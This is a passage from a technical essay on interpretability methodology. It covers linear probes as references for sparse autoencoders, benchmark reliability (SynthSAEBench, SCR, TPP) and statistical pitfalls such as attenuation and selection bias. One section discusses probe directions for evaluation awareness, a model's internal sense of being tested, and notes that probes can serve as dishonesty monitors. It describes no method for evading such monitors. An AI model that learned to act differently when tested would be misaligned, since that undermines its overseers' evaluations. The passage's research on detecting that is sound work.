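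Comparing a probe with a surface classifier also makes sense only if surface features shouldn't be enough to identify the concept. For "starts with S", a classifier that looks at the spelling is always right, so a probe can be a good reference without beating it. For concepts such as dishonesty or type of reasoning, a surface classifier that matches the probe is a serious warning that the probe may rely on surface features too.

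A more direct check is to test each probe on the labels of other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar and labelled them for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). Probes on the middle layers of two models were nearly perfect on their own concept and at chance on unrelated ones. A probe for one value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, scored below chance on that concept's other values, as it should, because each sentence can have only one value per concept.

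Mueller and colleagues also varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training data, while keeping the two unrelated in the test data. The probes' scores tracked their own concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse, with a sharp drop starting at a correlation of 0.9. A moderate correlation in the training data therefore need not ruin a probe if enough examples break the pattern. But the study covers only four concepts in artificial text, and the test can detect only cues that someone has labelled. A probe for politicians might pass the test for tense and sentiment but still respond to political content in general.

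### Directions that depend on the prompt

A probe's training prompts can determine its direction even without an obvious cue. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines directions for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of being tested. Researchers usually take the mean-difference direction between prompts explicitly framed as evaluations and prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then score how well this direction separates held-out examples and compare the scores across models.

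Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs, all placed around the same task text. The score for each model and pair was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, tested on the same 400 items.

On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair of framings, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. The three pairs used the same announcement of an evaluation and differed only in the wording for ordinary use. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within this range.

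Correlations over four models are unstable, so some changes of sign would be likely by chance. The repeatability of the slopes is stronger evidence. When Noël calculated them on separate halves of the test items, their estimated reliability was 0.874. The slopes were therefore fairly consistent within each prompt pair but differed between pairs. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding prompt pairs would improve a comparison between models based on one pair much more than adding test items, which would hardly help.

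The directions also differed between prompt pairs, with an average cosine of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same prompt pair but different task texts. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in direction to a component shared by all the prompts, 39.9% to the wording for evaluation and 31.5% to the wording for ordinary use. These shares suggest a cosine of about 0.6 to 0.7 for two prompt pairs that share one of the two wordings, and about 0.27 for two that share neither. The average over all combinations is 0.375, which matches the measured 0.37.

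Directions trained on two halves of the data can therefore have a near-perfect cosine with each other without representing the concept. If a latent's decoder matched one of these directions exactly, its cosine with a reference trained on different framings would be about 0.27, and a researcher would probably conclude that the sparse autoencoder had missed the concept. Averaging directions over prompts would help. If the parts specific to each prompt are unrelated, the cosine with the shared component rises from about 0.52 for a single direction to about 0.83 for the average of six directions with no framings in common. Even the shared component could reflect a cue that all the prompts have in common. Noël found that a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score, because surface form largely separated the test items.

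These directions are differences between averages rather than trained classifiers, and evaluation awareness is a vaguer concept than a first letter, so the exact numbers may not apply to other probes. But the check is easy to repeat. For example, Chanin and colleagues trained all their letter probes with one prompt format, and retraining them with another would show how much their directions depend on the format.

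### What arbitrary directions score

A direction unrelated to the labels scores an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but individual directions can score much higher or lower. Yen (2026) encountered this problem in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* when testing whether a probe transfers to a new setting. Yen changed a year in each of several short biographies, then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split them into single claims. When the instructions allowed corrections, the model sometimes replaced the altered year with the true one. Yen wanted to know whether the same internal mechanism operates when a model answers a question from memory even though the passage it was given has a different answer.

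Yen trained probes on 852 activations from this question-answering setting and applied them, without retraining, to the claims from the biographies. The cleanest comparison was between 108 claims with the true year and 62 with an altered year, all produced under the same instructions. At the last layer, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98, which by itself would look like strong evidence for a shared mechanism.

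Yen then scored 1,000 random directions on the same claims. At the last layer, the middle 95% of them had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. Before running this test, Yen had required the probe to beat both random directions and probes trained on shuffled labels in at least half of the 21 layers. But after a correction for the number of layers tested, only the last layer was significant, and only for two of the three ways of drawing random directions. When the random directions followed the covariance of the claims' activations, no layer was significant.

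Random directions can score this well when a few numbers in the activation vary far more than the rest. Suppose an activation has 1,001 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are 3 apart along one of them. A typical random direction gives that number little weight, so its AUROC is about 0.53, or 0.47 if the weight has the opposite sign. If that number instead has a standard deviation of 100 and the class means are 300 apart, it dominates the weighted sum, and the same direction has an AUROC of about 0.98 or 0.02. Yen considers high-variance directions a plausible explanation for the wide range but did not test this.

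Other results also suggest that the classes were easy to separate. Probes trained directly on the claims had AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 at every layer, even when the classes differed only in which version of the biography the claims came from. A separate model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other reached 0.998 on the claims with true and altered years.

The transferred probe may still have detected the conflict. Its AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer was above the usual range for random directions, and it reached only 0.665 on a comparison between recalled and copied details without a conflict. But the evidence is much weaker than 0.98 suggests. Random directions are a more realistic baseline for a reference probe than 0.5, provided their covariance is similar to that of the activations. Beating that baseline only shows that a direction is unusually informative about the labels,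 and a probe for a surface cue can also beat it.

### Deleting the direction

All the tests so far concern what a probe can detect. To find out whether the model uses the probe's direction, researchers often delete it and see whether the model gets worse at a task. If ŵ is the probe direction, the ablated activation is

x′ = x − (x·ŵ)ŵ

The ablated activation has nothing left along ŵ, so the original probe gives every example the same score. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that information about the concept usually survives this deletion. The model's performance after ablation therefore doesn't establish whether the model needed the concept, although many researchers read a large drop as evidence that it did and no drop as evidence that it didn't.

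A probe with a high AUROC can still be the wrong reference, as an activation with two numbers shows. Suppose the model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The model fails if later layers use the first copy, even though y is still in the activation. If they use the second copy, the deletion doesn't change the model's output, even though the model may depend entirely on y.

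Jiang trained small models on tasks with known internal states, such as whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones (parity) and how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the ablated activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original accuracy. This check requires training only one extra probe, and without it a researcher can't tell whether an ablation removed a concept or just one way of reading it.

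Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to remove the concept more completely. It finds a probe direction, deletes it, trains a new probe on what remains and repeats this until no linear probe can beat chance. It then deletes all these directions inside the running model and measures the change in behaviour. Jiang added a comparison with the same number of random directions, since deleting many directions can damage a model whatever they represent. The losses are fractions of the model's accuracy above chance:

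| Task and model | Directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small Mamba-2 | 66 on average | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Order of permutations, small transformer | 96 on average | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

Mamba-2 is a recurrent alternative to the transformer, and Pythia-160M is a small pretrained language model. On parity and permutations, deleting a single direction had lowered the small models' performance by at most 4.9%, which made the probe's information look irrelevant. Deleting the larger sets of directions reversed that conclusion in most cases. The bracket rows show why the comparison with random directions matters. On that task, deleting 100 random directions from the transformer's 128-number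 activations removed 59% of its accuracy above chance, so much of the loss from deleting 100 probe directions may have nothing to do with what the probe reads. The difference between probe and random directions is much clearer when 32 are deleted.

These results are strong evidence against reading too much into a single deletion, but larger deletions also have limits. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit on the number of directions, so the concept was still partly readable in the other 12. Non-linear traces may survive even when no linear probe succeeds. Deleting dozens of directions may also remove other information that the model needs. Deleting random directions controls for the number of directions removed, but not for how much the model uses them. In one run on a small Mamba model, deleting 23 directions left a new probe at chance on parity, yet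 the model solved the task as well as before.

The layer with the highest AUROC is also not necessarily the best place to look for a direction the model uses. On bracket depth in Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but ablating the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

The ablation on "short" avoided this problem because it tested only whether one latent's effect on spelling came through the probe direction, not whether the model needed that direction to identify the letter.

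### Latents that match but never fire

Causal tests can also expose a bad match between a latent and a good direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a toy model whose true feature directions are known. It compresses 32 features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction. Bal then removed or activated the matching latent to see how the model's output changed.

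In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching latents were causally inert, meaning that they never fired when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE. Some of the inert latents had a cosine of almost exactly 1, so high cosines were very misleading in the badly trained SAE but only occasionally misleading in the well-trained one.

Ignoring the sign of the cosine explains part of the problem. A crowded model may store two features in opposite directions, such as A along (1, 0) and B along (−1, 0). A latent with encoder and decoder directions (1, 0) fires for A, but its input is negative for B, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The absolute cosine is 1 for both features, so the latent counts as a match for B as well. Ablating it has no effect when only B is present, although a researcher can still produce B by subtracting the decoder direction from the activation. In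 the badly trained SAE, the matching latent also failed to fire because the design allows only a fixed number of latents to fire at once, and others ranked above it.

Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a latent that passed the cosine test, and one of the seven was inert. Seven is too few to estimate a rate, since a 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to about 58%. The audit is good evidence that this failure can happen, but not that it is common in well-trained SAEs.

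A latent can also affect much more than the concept it matches. Mueller and colleagues found that most SAE latents in their experiment predicted only one concept. But when they steered a model with the best latent for each concept, unrelated concepts changed too. When the concepts were only weakly correlated in the training data, the effect on the target was on average 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on unrelated concepts, depending on the SAE and the model.

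### Readability without use

For comparisons based on predictions, a probe used as a reference for readability doesn't seem to need to pass the causal tests. If a researcher wants to know whether a latent detects French text as well as a linear classifier can, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the classifier's direction. The same is true of a monitor for spam or dishonesty, which only has to flag the right cases. Requiring a causal effect would reject useful detectors for a reason unrelated to detection.

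This argument is much less convincing when the comparison uses the probe's direction. In the example where the model stores y twice, a probe with weights (1, 0) and a latent with encoder direction (0, 1) both predict y perfectly, but their cosine is 0. Even if only readability matters, a score based on cosine would wrongly reject the latent, while a score based on predictions would accept it. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments on real activations, the Llama probes clearly beat both controls for position on average, yet the median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was only 0.30.

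The revised absorption score of Karvonen and colleagues assumes not only that the feature is readable but also that the probe direction is the feature's own, and it includes no ablation to check this. The ablation on "short" gives that assumption some support for first letters, but a high AUROC for a new concept would not give similar support.

A probe still needs to be tested for surface cues. If it identifies the dataset instead of the type of reasoning, it only shows how well the dataset can be read from the model's activations. One check is to train the probe twice, with different prompts and sources of text, and then compare the two directions and their predictions on new examples. If the predictions agree but the directions don't, the probe may still serve as a standard for detection, but researchers have no good reason to compare latents with either direction.

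## Do scores based on probes track the true features when these are known?

Training a probe twice can show that its direction is unstable, but two probes with matching directions could both be wrong. To check a probe or a latent against the feature itself, researchers need activations whose features they already know. They can be sure of those features only if they make the activations artificially.

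### Activations built from a known dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a generator for such activations. The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features. Each is a direction d_i of length one in a space of 768 dimensions, and an activation is

x = Σ c_i d_i + b

where c_i is how strongly feature i fires and b is a constant vector. About 34 features fire at a time. Some fire often and most are rare, as with concepts in ordinary text. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with a root and three levels below it. A feature can fire only when its parent does, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog, and at most one of a parent's four children can fire at once.

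The SAE trains on x alone. Afterwards, two scores measure its true quality. The direction score pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that make the total cosine similarity as large as possible, and takes the average. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, the recommended size, it is

direction score = (1/4096) Σ |w_j·d_i|

where w_j is the decoder direction of latent j, d_i is the feature paired with it, and the sum runs over the pairs. The firing score matches each latent to its closest feature and measures F1, with "the latent fires" as the prediction and "the feature fires" as the label. A latent that points exactly along its feature but fires on too many inputs does well on the first score and badly on the second.

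Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear probes on the activations to predict when each of the 4,096 most common features fires. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.9999 and a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best type of SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Part of the F1 gap may again come from the cutoffs, since only the probes' cutoffs were tuned on labelled data. The result is still good evidence that linear probes can predict features accurately when the features are directions and the labels are correct.

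Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report no cosines between the probes and the true features, so their results don't show that the probes find the right directions. Some of these cosines may well be low, because a feature at the bottom of a tree always fires with its three ancestors. If all four fire with similar strength, and the ancestors are otherwise rare, the difference between the means of the positives and negatives is roughly the sum of four directions at right angles, so its cosine with the feature is about 0.5. Logistic regression should give the ancestors less weight, because they also fire without the feature, but it also adjusts its weights to cancel interference from other features.

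### What sparse probing gets right

The true features of real language models are unknown, so benchmarks on these models rely on proxies, many based on probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin tested several proxies from SAEBench, which he had helped to write, against the known features of SynthSAEBench-16k.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. He also included three deliberately broken SAEs (two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions) and a perfect one, whose latents exactly reproduced the 4,096 most common features. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of the 16,384 features its own latent, so he assumed it would learn roughly the most common 4,096. The other 12,288 serve as a control, since a good proxy shouldn't reward an SAE for features it wasn't expected to learn.

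For sparse probing, he built 92 classification tasks. Some ask whether a single feature is firing and others whether a combination of two or three is, because one human concept may correspond to several features, as with capital and lowercase L. He then ranked the 35 trained SAEs by proxy score and by true quality and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is +1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Correlations with the direction score were:

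| Sparse probing task | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single common feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Combination of common features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Combination of common and rarer features | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Single rarer feature (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Combination of rarer features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Sparse probing therefore ranks SAEs reasonably well by their directions. Its agreement with the firing score is weaker, and for single common features at k = 16 it is slightly negative (−0.22). Chanin points out that the probe can learn its own cutoff for each latent, so a latent that fires too often lowers the probing score only a little. He leniently counts a proxy as successful if it tracks either measure.

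The drop to 0.49 for single features at k = 16 probably comes from saturation. With 16 latents to choose from, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The task was too easy to show which SAEs were better, and easy probing tasks can produce misleading comparisons in this way.

The link between sparse probing and direction quality is also indirect. The probe uses only the latents' activations, which depend on the encoder, whereas the direction score uses only the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B, sparse probing accuracy stayed at about 0.86. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents reached 0.74. Sparse probing can track direction quality across normally trained SAEs because their encoders and decoders tend to improve together, but it can't detect a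 fault confined to the decoder.

### Two tests that perturb probes

SAEBench includes two tests that do use the decoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced them to test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tries to repair a biased probe. With short biographies as the data, it works as follows:

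1. Train a linear probe to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The probe can succeed by reading profession, gender or both.
2. Find the N latents most closely linked to gender.
3. Set these latents to zero and apply the same probe to the SAE's output.
4. Measure its accuracy at predicting profession on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

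The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the latents are deleted, and A_best is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession without the bias. If this raises the biased probe's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the unbiased probe reaches 0.90, the score is 0.5.

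Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data, only texts divided into several classes, such as professions:

1. Train one probe per class.
2. For each class, find the N latents that contribute most to its probe.
3. Set these latents to zero and measure how much accuracy each probe loses.
4. Subtract the average loss of the other probes from the loss of the targeted one, and average over the classes.

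If deleting the latents for nurses lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.05 on average, the score for nurses is 0.25.

In the 2024 version, Karvonen and colleagues choose latents for both tests by

I = (d·w)(a₊ − a₋)

where d is the latent's decoder direction, w is the probe's weights, and a₊ and a₋ are the latent's average activations on positive and negative examples. The product of activation and d·w is the same quantity that the revised absorption score adds up. Chanin describes the SCR in SAEBench as choosing latents by the difference in activation alone, but the probe still determines the score. Both tests measure what deletion does to probes, and neither checks whether the language model's own behaviour changes.

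### How the two tests fail

For the synthetic version of SCR, Chanin used 9 to 12 pairs of features per run, with one feature as the target and the other as the bias. For TPP, he used 60 groups of four sibling features. Correlations with the direction score were:

| Test | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, common features | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
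| TPP, rarer features (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

With N = 10 latents deleted, the number Chanin treats as standard, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though SCR otherwise looked acceptable. With 50 or more deleted, better SAEs tended to score worse. The fixed number of deletions may explain both results. An SAE that spreads a feature over ten latents benefits from all ten deletions, but a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the feature. The other nine deletions can then only remove something else, such as the feature's ancestors or information about the target.

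TPP at N = 10 had almost no relation to the direction score for the features the SAEs were supposed to have learned. At every size, it tracked quality better on the control features, which suggests that it responds to how SAEs mix features. Its correlations with the firing score for common features were negative at all three sizes, between −0.69 and −0.49.

Chanin also followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B, since a quality score should rise as an SAE trains. TPP rose for all four SAEs when he deleted up to 10 latents, but fell for all four when he deleted 50 or more. SCR with 10 latents deleted fell for two of the four, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that both scores rose on average during training. Both findings can hold, because their SAEs gained 85% of their final SCR score in the first 20 million tokens,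 and Chanin's slopes exclude the first 100 million. The declines show that scores can fall with further training, but not that an untrained SAE would outscore a trained one.

Both tests do detect badly broken SAEs. On a real SAE, shuffling the decoder cut SCR from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. Some of the failures may be specific to one synthetic model. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the features fire, TPP's correlation with the direction score on common features rose from 0.18 to between 0.65 and 0.77. But these figures include the broken and perfect SAEs, which makes a positive correlation easier to get.

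SCR's correlation, calculated without those controls, varied from +0.90 to −0.10 across the same synthetic models. Chanin considers this variation too large to be sampling noise, but each altered model had only five trained SAEs. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so I would put little weight on the variation by itself. How the probe is trained also affects the correlation. In one run, raising the probe's batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with the direction score from 0.79 to 0.54, although the SAEs were the same.

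SAEBench's favourable assessment of Matryoshka SAEs rests partly on SCR and TPP, but Matryoshka SAEs also had the best direction and firing scores in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main comparison. Other claims based on SCR and TPP may not have such separate support. *The Signs Were Always There* (June 2026) uses TPP to compare an SAE with concepts found without training one. It reports that these concepts allow cleaner removal than the SAE at the largest number of deletions. Chanin found that, with many deletions, TPP falls as SAEs train, so this advantage is weak evidence that the concepts are better.

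### Noise when nothing has changed

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each need to differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the gap is significant at the 5% level. The factor 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

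| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

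For TPP at N = 10, the smallest reliable gap is larger than the average score, so a single run can hardly distinguish one working SAE from another. The two declines in SCR during training are about 0.09 and 0.05 over the period the slopes cover, so both exceed this noise.

The steadiest version of sparse probing uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin attributes its reliability to averaging over more datasets, which reduces the influence of any one of them, and to choosing the penalty by cross-validation, which makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary setting. This version also separated the four SAEs in the long training run better than any other probe-based score, though less clearly than plain reconstruction error did.

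Even this version didn't reliably separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one Matryoshka design from three random starting points each. At k = 1 and k = 5, the choice of variant explained about a quarter of the variance in the scores, and the rest came from the starting point and from fluctuations during training. At k = 16, a different variant scored best for each starting point. Chanin didn't test the 113-dataset version against known features. Its low noise shows that it is repeatable, but the evidence that sparse probing tracks true directions comes from the synthetic tasks.

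### What artificial activations leave out

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a single direction by design, although some concepts in real models are not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the number of features, how strongly they correlate and how deep their hierarchies go, because nobody knows these values for a real model. They regard the benchmark as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence than failure, because a real model may have properties that nobody thought to include.

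The synthetic labels are also unrealistically good. Probes on synthetic data are trained on a record of when the feature fired, whereas probes on language models are trained on labels for the text. The synthetic tasks therefore leave out wrong labels, punctuation that gives away the answer and prompts that change the probe's direction. They also can't show whether a model uses what a probe detects, because no model computes anything with these activations. A proxy that passes has been tested only on cases where labels and features are identical or simple combinations of each other.

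### Board games and known circuits

With board games, researchers can study a real trained network and have exact labels. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model that learned Othello from lists of moves, without being told the rules or shown a board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used Othello and chess models to evaluate SAEs. The chess model learned from 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The moves determine what is on every square, so researchers can label the board without error. Linear probes can recover the board from the chess model's activations.

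Knowing the board does not tell us which features the model uses to represent it. The Othello probes failed with the labels "white or black" but succeeded on the same boards with "mine or theirs". An SAE could therefore score badly against the first set of labels even if it represented the board in the model's own terms. Othello may also be a poor guide to the sparsity of language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that Othello features are far denser than those of language models. In some late parts of the Othello model, nearly as many features were active at once as the activation has dimensions (128).

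A third approach uses a task whose mechanism in a language model researchers have already worked out. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced the circuit for this task, including the information its components pass on. Makelov and colleagues used labels for that information, such as which name is repeated, to build a supervised dictionary of directions, then compared SAEs with it. They tested whether reconstructions preserve the information the task needs and whether changing a few latents can control the answer.

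This reference is closer to what the model uses than an ordinary probe, but it requires detailed knowledge of each task. Karvonen and colleagues note that this makes it hard to scale. They also describe SAGE, a framework by Venhoff and colleagues (2024) that automates the search for the relevant parts of a model and uses supervised dictionaries as approximate ground truth. The ground truth is only approximate because researchers fit these dictionaries to labels, just as they fit probes. A supervised dictionary is a better reference than a probe only to the extent that interventions confirm that its directions control the model's answers.

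## How do differences in probe difficulty distort comparisons?

Any reference fitted to labels will be more accurate for some concepts than for others. This does little harm when researchers score two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against the same probe for the same concept. It matters much more when they compare concepts, layers or models, for example to find out whether SAEs absorb weekdays more often than first letters. A difference between the two measured absorption rates could come from the SAEs or from the probes.

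### What makes a concept hard to probe

Probe difficulty is how hard a concept is to classify from activations, measured by the held-out score that a fixed probing procedure reaches. A low score has at least six possible causes, and researchers could remove several of them without changing the model:

| Cause of a low score | What could raise the score in the same model | Is it a fact about the model? |
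|---|---|---|
| Few positive examples | More examples | No |
| Wrong labels | Corrected labels | No |
| Overlap with similar concepts | Negative examples that are easier to tell apart | Partly |
| Non-linear coding | A different label, or a non-linear classifier | Yes, for that label |
| Wrong token or layer | A search over positions and layers | No |
| The model doesn't represent the concept | Only a cue that accompanies the concept | Yes |

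The number of positives alone can greatly change a probe's AUROC. In the earlier example with 1,000 numbers per activation, increasing the positives from 5 to 100 raised the AUROC from 0.88 to above 0.99, although the classes stayed equally far apart.

Wrong labels in the test set limit the score that even a perfect probe can reach. Suppose that both classes are equally common and that a random share e of the labels is wrong. If the probe has an AUROC of A on the correct labels, its expected AUROC on the recorded labels is

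measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

Kantamneni and colleagues found that three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels in CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If all those disagreements were random label errors in balanced data, even a perfect probe for grammaticality would have an AUROC of only about 0.75. It would miss a threshold of 0.8 however clearly the model represents grammar.

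Overlap depends partly on how far apart the model represents the positives and negatives, and partly on which negatives the researcher chooses. A probe for Spanish text will probably score higher when the negatives are in German than when they are in Portuguese.

A model can also store the information needed to identify a concept in a form that no linear probe can use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the concept is present when they are equal. The positives are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the negatives are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. This may be why the Othello probes did badly on white and black stones. A stone's colour depends on whose stone it is and whose turn it is, in the same way that the concept in this example depends on the two numbers.

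Probing the wrong layer can hide a concept that the model represents well. The choice of layer also matters for steering. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the layers where steering with a single direction worked best differed between concepts. A researcher who uses the same layer for every concept can therefore wrongly conclude that no single direction captures a concept, when the layer was badly chosen.

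For each concept, Robertson and colleagues computed 500 difference vectors per layer, from five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions, and measured how well the vectors agreed in direction. Searching only the 15 layers with the best agreement cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best steering result by an average of 39.8%. Concepts whose direction varied more between questions still took longer to search (a correlation of 0.44) and steered less well at best (−0.46). This evidence about steering applies to probing only by analogy, but it is a reason to be suspicious when a benchmark probes every concept at the same layer.

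### Noisy probes lower the cosine

Suppose the model writes a concept along a direction c, and a researcher compares a probe direction p with a latent's decoder direction d. All three have length one. We can split p and d into a part along c and an error at right angles to it:

p = r c + √(1 − r²) e_p

d = s c + √(1 − s²) e_d

Here r and s are the true cosines of the probe and the latent with the concept, and e_p and e_d are the directions of their errors, also of length one. The researcher doesn't know r or s, and observes only

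p·d = r s + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) (e_p·e_d)

If the errors are independent, e_p·e_d will be close to zero in an activation with thousands of numbers, which leaves the product r s. A latent with a true cosine of 0.8 would then score 0.76 against a good probe (r = 0.95) and 0.48 against a poor one (r = 0.6). This weakening is called attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it for correlations in 1904.

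Because of attenuation, an SAE can seem to have learned fewer concepts just because the probes are worse. With a cutoff of 0.7, the latent in the example would count as a match for the concept with the good probe but not for the one with the poor probe. Even a perfect latent would fall below the cutoff with the poor probe, because their cosine would be 0.6.

An AUROC threshold does little to prevent this distortion. The probes trained on 5 and 100 positives would both pass a threshold of 0.85, but their cosines with the true direction were 0.33 and 0.85. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction would therefore score about 0.26 against the first probe and 0.68 against the second.

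Shared errors instead raise the observed cosine. Probes and SAEs learn from similar activations, so both may pick up a feature that usually accompanies the concept. For the earlier poor probe, with r = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the observed cosine rises from 0.48 to 0.72 if e_p·e_d is 0.5. If the errors are identical, it reaches 0.96, which makes the latent look much better than it is.

For a single concept and independent errors, attenuation multiplies every latent's cosine by the same r, so it doesn't change which SAE ranks first. But r can differ between concepts, layers or models, and a difference in cosine may then reflect the probes more than the latents.

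### The probe chooses which examples count

The absorption rate covers only the positives that the probe detects, and these can be badly unrepresentative. Suppose a concept has 600 easy positives and 400 hard ones, and absorption occurs in 10% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. A probe that detects all 1,000 positives gives a rate of 22% (60 + 160 = 220 cases), while a probe that detects only the easy ones gives 10% (60 of 600).

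A researcher who used the good probe for one concept and the poor probe for another would conclude that the SAE absorbs the first concept more than twice as often, even if the true rates were equal.

The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let z be 1 for positives that the probe detects and 0 for the others, and let a be 1 where absorption occurs and 0 elsewhere. Then

reported rate − true rate = Cov(z, a) / (average of z)

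The covariance Cov(z, a) is the average of z × a minus the product of the averages of z and a. In the example it is 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.22 = −0.072. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.12, which is 10% minus 22%. If detection and absorption are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and even a probe that misses most positives gives the right rate on average.

If absorption is more common among the easy positives, the poor probe overestimates its rate instead. With rates of 40% for the easy positives and 10% for the hard ones, the true rate is 28%, but the poor probe gives 40%. Either pattern is plausible for first letters. Common words may be the most likely to have their own latents, which would make absorption common among words that are probably easy to probe. But a word whose activation contains little of the letter's direction may be hard for both the probe and the main latent to detect.

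The rate of absorption can differ a lot within one letter. Peng and colleagues measured how often latents fired on words with particular prefixes, using spelling rather than a probe as the standard. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on every word beginning with "ah", but on only 24% of those with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as". Three other latents each specialised in one of the last three prefixes and fired on 78 to 89% of its words. If a probe had detected only the words beginning with "ah", this SAE would have appeared to have no absorption.

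### Easy tasks hide differences

When a concept is so easy that every method scores close to the maximum, a large difference between methods can look negligible. Under the same normal approximation as before, if the latents from two SAEs separate the classes of a hard concept by 1 and 2 standard deviations, their AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.92. If the separations are 4 and 5 standard deviations on an easy concept, the AUROCs are 0.998 and 0.9998.

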